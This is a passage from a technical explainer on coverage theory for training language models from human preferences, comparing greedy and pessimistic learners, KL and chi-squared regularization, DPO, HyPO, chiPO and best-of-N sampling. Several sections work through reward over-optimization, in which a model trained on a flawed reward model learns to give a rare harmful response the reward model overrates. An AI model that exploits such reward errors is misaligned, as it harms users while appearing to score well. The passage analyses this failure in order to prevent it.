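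With d features, the error in θ is of order √(d/n), but only in directions in which the compared responses differ. Suppose raters see two responses with citations for half of the prompts and two without for the other half. The log covers both kinds of response but contains no information about whether raters prefer citations.

Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared learning from numerical ratings with learning from differences between ratings. In a simulation where pairs rarely contained both a good and a bad action, learning from the ratings led to better decisions. Learning from differences became more useful when some prompts received higher ratings regardless of the response, because subtraction removes that shift. On real language-model responses, learning from differences did better when each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. At 512, it reduced the loss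 by 10% to 24%, depending on which reward model supplied the ratings.

### Greedy and pessimistic selection

Lee and colleagues also show how an error in the learned reward affects the final policy. Their bounds use the two coefficients from the first section. C(π) is the average over prompts of one divided by the reference probability of the policy's response, and C_F replaces that response with the rarest one that some function in F would rank first. Let γ be a bound on the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, after subtracting each prompt's average. A greedy learner picks the response with the highest estimate and loses at most

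2γ √(C_F − 1).

A pessimistic learner subtracts γ√(C(π) − 1) from each policy's estimated value before choosing, and loses at most

2γ √(C(π*) − 1).

In the hospital's problem, C_F is 200 and C(π*) is 10. If γ is 0.01, the greedy learner can lose up to 0.28 and the pessimistic one up to 0.06. The bounds use C − 1 because the errors average to zero within each prompt. If the reference model always gives the same response, the coefficient for that response is 1, so C − 1 is zero and there is no difference between responses to misestimate.

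Zhu and colleagues prove that, under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks as 1/√n, while a greedy learner's expected loss is at least 0.1 on some problems, whatever the sample size. So this gap isn't just a product of loose bounds.

Pessimism is harder to apply to a neural network than to a linear reward. Lee and colleagues note that their rule requires a value for γ, which can depend on how badly the function class fits the true reward. Nobody knows this misfit in advance, and a worst-case bound may be too loose to be useful.

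### How a small reward error can produce a harmful model

Most developers use a simpler safeguard. They train the new model to maximize

E_π[ r̂(x, a) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's own responses. The penalty discourages the new model from moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. Zhu and colleagues suggest such regularization as one way to introduce pessimism. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r̂/β) and rescales.

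But the penalty doesn't always prevent over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting. Over-optimization happens because the data don't cover all the alternatives, so the learner can't directly evaluate the missing ones.

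Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in a million attempts. That response has a true reward of 0, but the reward model predicts 1. Every other response has a true reward of 0.5, which the reward model predicts exactly. The reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is only 0.001, yet a learner that maximizes the predicted reward without a penalty always gives the harmful response.

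With the KL penalty, the result depends on β. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives the harmful response about 0.015% of the time. The rate rises to 2.2% at β = 0.05 and 99.8% at β = 0.025. At β = 0.025, the predicted reward is almost 1 and the true reward is almost 0.

The raters would probably never have seen the harmful response. Ten thousand comparisons contain 20,000 responses, which have only a 2% chance of including it. A held-out set from the reference model would probably miss it too. If developers instead trained the model at β = 0.05 and had raters examine 100 of its responses, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was harmful. Labeling the new model's responses provides the coverage that the original log lacks, but Huang and colleagues point out that collecting such labels is often costly or impractical.

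### Why direct preference optimization needs broad coverage

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the optimal KL-regularized policy in reverse. If π is that policy, the reward must be

r(x, a) = β log( π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) ) + a constant for the prompt.

Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant and gives a loss that depends only on the new model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. Training needs no new samples from the model, so DPO is simpler and takes less compute than reinforcement learning with a reward model.

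However, the loss doesn't control what happens to responses outside the data. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good responses a probability of 50% each and a third response 0%. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the new model's probabilities for the first two. A model that gives them 5% each and the third response 90% fits the comparisons exactly as well as the reference model.

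Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even under the more favourable assumption that the reward implied by the new model, including its constant, is accurate on average over the data. In the example with β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 on each of the first two responses still lets the model put 9.5% of its probability on the third. The KL divergence is then infinite, so the regularized objective is minus infinity. They prove a similar result for identity preference optimization, another offline method.

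The infinite loss comes from the penalty in the objective, and real language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero. The loss in reward is much smaller, because the model gives the third response only 9.5% of the time. But if that response were dangerous, 9.5% would be far too often.

To rule out such failures, Song and colleagues require all-policy coverage, which they call global coverage, with coefficient C_glo. If the implied reward has mean squared error ε on the data, DPO's loss is then of order C_glo√ε.

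In this analysis, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) requires less coverage than DPO. RLHF fits a separate reward model, then samples responses from the policy being trained. If predicted rewards lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance. The loss is of order C_KL√ε, where C_KL is the largest ratio among those policies, so this bound is never worse than DPO's.

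"Online" here means only that the model being trained generates new responses. The old reward model scores them, so training adds no information about human preferences. The new responses are useful because they let the learner measure and limit its own policy's KL divergence.

The smaller coefficient, C_KL, can still be too large to be useful. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the KL limit is 40. A policy within that limit can put almost 80% of its probability on a response whose reference probability is e^−50, so C_KL is at least 4 × 10²¹. Requiring a bound on C_KL is also a stronger condition than single-policy coverage, because the bound must hold for every policy within the KL limit. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF cannot give a meaningful guarantee under single-policy coverage.

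### The experiment with online samples

Song and colleagues used this analysis to design hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It combines the DPO loss on the recorded comparisons with a KL penalty estimated from the new model's own responses, which need no labels. They tested it on summarizing posts from the TL;DR dataset, using two sizes of the Pythia language model and three random seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from reference |
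|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO produced better summaries than DPO while staying closer to the reference model. Its win rate was still lower than the one PPO, a standard online method, had achieved in earlier work. The second experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fine-tuned for general chat. HyPO scored 30.7 on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4 for DPO. On MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, but the model had scored 8.10 before fine-tuning.

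These results support controlling the KL divergence with online samples. The experiments didn't test the coverage theorem directly, because they didn't compare datasets with broad and narrow coverage.

Moving probability to responses outside the data can be correct. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), each with a reference probability of one third. If raters see only the first two and prefer the second, a linear reward implies that the third is better still. A fitted policy might then give the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both rated responses become less likely, including the preferred one, and this is correct if the reward really is linear.

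Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses together. Song and colleagues regard this as desirable when the model extrapolates correctly, but Huang and colleagues show that it can also happen when the model extrapolates wrongly. We can't tell which is happening from the falling probabilities alone. As with the untried dose in the first section, the answer depends on an assumption that we can't test with the data.

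### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Suppose a new model moves 1% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of e^−50 and scales down everything else in proportion. Its KL divergence is

0.01 · ln(0.01/e^−50) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.44.

That is tiny compared with the values of 27 to 69 in the summarization experiment. But the averaged coverage coefficient from the first section, which here equals E_π[π/π_ref], is

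0.01²/e^−50 + 0.99² ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷.

The chi-squared divergence is this coefficient minus one (Huang and colleagues use a definition that halves it). It averages the probability ratio itself, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. Making a response e^50 times rarer multiplies the ratio by e^50 but adds only 50 to its logarithm.

The ratio is the right quantity for limiting reward errors. If ε is the root-mean-square reward error on the data and C is the new policy's averaged coefficient, the error in the policy's estimated reward can be as large as about ε√C. Subtracting a penalty of βC leaves

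ε√C − βC ≤ ε²/(4β),

however poorly the data cover the policy. A KL penalty can't provide such a limit, because it may grow only as fast as the logarithm of C.

### Adding chi-squared regularization to DPO

Huang and colleagues build the stronger penalty into DPO by changing one function in its loss. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π/π_ref, their method, χPO, uses

z + log z.

This corresponds to penalizing the chi-squared and KL divergences together. The method keeps the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the formula that turns policies into rewards. The method also clips extreme values in the loss.

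For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the combined penalty raises the probability of any response by at most a factor of order 1 + R/β. Under the KL penalty alone, the factor can be of order e^(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, 1 + R/β is 21 and e^(R/β) is about 500 million. The next table applies both penalties to the harmful response that the reference model gives once in a million attempts.

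| β | Frequency with KL penalty | Frequency with χPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.0005% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
| 0.025 | 99.8% | 0.0018% |

The same limit applies to excellent responses that the reference model rarely gives. Without better data, χPO can't distinguish them from overrated responses, so it is slow to adopt either.

Its guarantee has the single-policy form. Leaving out a factor for the range of the implied rewards, the loss against a comparator with averaged coefficient C is at most of order

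e^(2R) · √( C log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

The policy class must contain the optimal policy under the combined penalty, and the reference model must have generated both responses in each pair. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters almost always agree when rewards differ greatly, so it is hard to estimate the size of the difference from their choices. The factor is about 7 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5.

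Reaching this rate also requires a β that suits the comparator, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose the best one from data. A default value gives a bound proportional to C instead of √C, so for a comparator with a coefficient of 10, the same guarantee requires ten times as much data.

The two methods are compared on a problem with four responses. One response is safe, with a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Another has a reward of 0. The other two are rare, each with a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One of these rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. There is a roughly 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then prefer the wrong one.

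With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the DPO solution puts about 96% of its probability on the bad rare response and loses 0.48 relative to the safe response. The χPO solution puts about 0.5% on that bad response and loses only 0.003. A larger β helps DPO, but even with the best β it loses about 0.03, because a stronger penalty also keeps the model from moving away from the fourth response. Huang and colleagues prove that adding a term to DPO that trains the model to imitate the reference model's responses doesn't solve the problem either.

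χPO's guarantee assumes that a single reward explains the raters' preferences. Preferences can instead be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The usual aim is then an equilibrium policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough for this, as Cui and Du found for games. A version of χPO that plays against itself succeeds under an intermediate condition, weaker than both all-policy coverage and the unilateral coverage that Cui and Du required.

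### When KL-regularized learning is fast

The KL penalty looks better if we count it as part of the goal. Define J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref), and let π_β be the policy that maximizes J_β under the true reward. Suppose a pessimistic reward model r̂ never exceeds the true reward r. If π̂ maximizes the same objective with r̂ in place of r, then

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_{π_β}[ (r − r̂)² ] / (2β).

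To derive this, we raise the reward gradually from r̂ to r and follow the optimal policy at each step. The loss equals a weighted average of the variance of r − r̂ under these policies, divided by 2β. Each variance is at most the mean square of r − r̂ under the same policy. This mean square is largest under π_β, because raising the reward moves probability towards responses where r − r̂ is larger.

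Only π_β needs good coverage, and the loss scales with the square of the gap. If the gap shrinks as 1/√n, the loss shrinks as 1/n, so halving the loss takes twice as much data instead of four times as much.

This is consistent with the case for χPO, whose guarantee concerns the ordinary return, J. A policy that samples from the best tenth of the reference model's responses has a KL divergence from it of ln 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.1, the penalty can make the learned policy's ordinary return up to 0.23 lower than this comparator's, in addition to the loss above. A smaller β reduces this gap but increases the other loss. Balancing the two brings back the slower 1/√n rate, and π_β may also become harder to cover as β shrinks.

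The fast rate also depends on r̂ being a lower bound for every response. The reward model in the harmful example violates this condition, and a KL penalty doesn't correct it.

### Best-of-N sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the reference model generates N responses and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward. No response can become more than N times as likely as under the reference model, so the coverage coefficient is at most N.

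Drawing 299 samples gives a 95% chance of getting at least one response from the reference model's best 1%. But a larger N also makes the system more likely to draw a response that the reward model overrates. The system returns the harmful response from the earlier example at most 0.03% of the time with N = 300, but 63% of the time with a million samples.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that for some problems, the loss from best-of-N sampling is at least about 0.17 · ε√N, where ε measures the reward model's error and N is the number of responses sampled. For ε = 0.05, this lower bound is about 0.07 at N = 64 and 0.27 at N = 1,024. Using more computation to sample more responses can therefore make the chosen response worse.

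### Coverage in later training

Overrated responses matter less when a program can check the answer, as in many mathematics and coding tasks. Training then mainly requires the base model, the model before this training, to give correct responses often enough. This is single-policy coverage again, with the base model as the logging policy.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies how pre-training on large amounts of text provides coverage. Coverage predicted Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N responses is correct, better than KL divergence did. During pre-training, the KL divergence from the data distribution kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse.

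For example, suppose one model gives the correct solution to each of ten problems with probability 1%, while another does so with probability 5% on nine problems and one in ten million on the tenth. The second model has a higher average log-probability on the correct solutions. With 1,000 attempts per problem, however, the first will almost certainly solve all ten, while the second will almost certainly fail on the tenth.

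Reinforcement learning doesn't easily repair such a gap, because it can't reinforce a response that the model never samples. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for producing a particular quotation. The unmodified Qwen3-8B Base model and one fine-tuned variant gave the quotation too little probability and didn't learn it at all.

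An online learner is also very unlikely to sample a harmful response with a probability of e^−50, so training may never find what the KL penalty permits in the earlier calculation. But updates that reward other responses can raise the probability of similar harmful ones, and DPO can raise a response's probability without ever sampling it.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) also points out that policy optimization samples responses from the model being trained, whereas best-of-N sampling always draws from the base model. Coverage therefore changes during training, and good initial coverage may not last. Suppose early updates reduce the probability of a correct method from 1% to 0.001%. Before those updates, a batch of 1,000 responses would contain about ten examples of the method. Afterward, it would have only a 1% chance of containing any.
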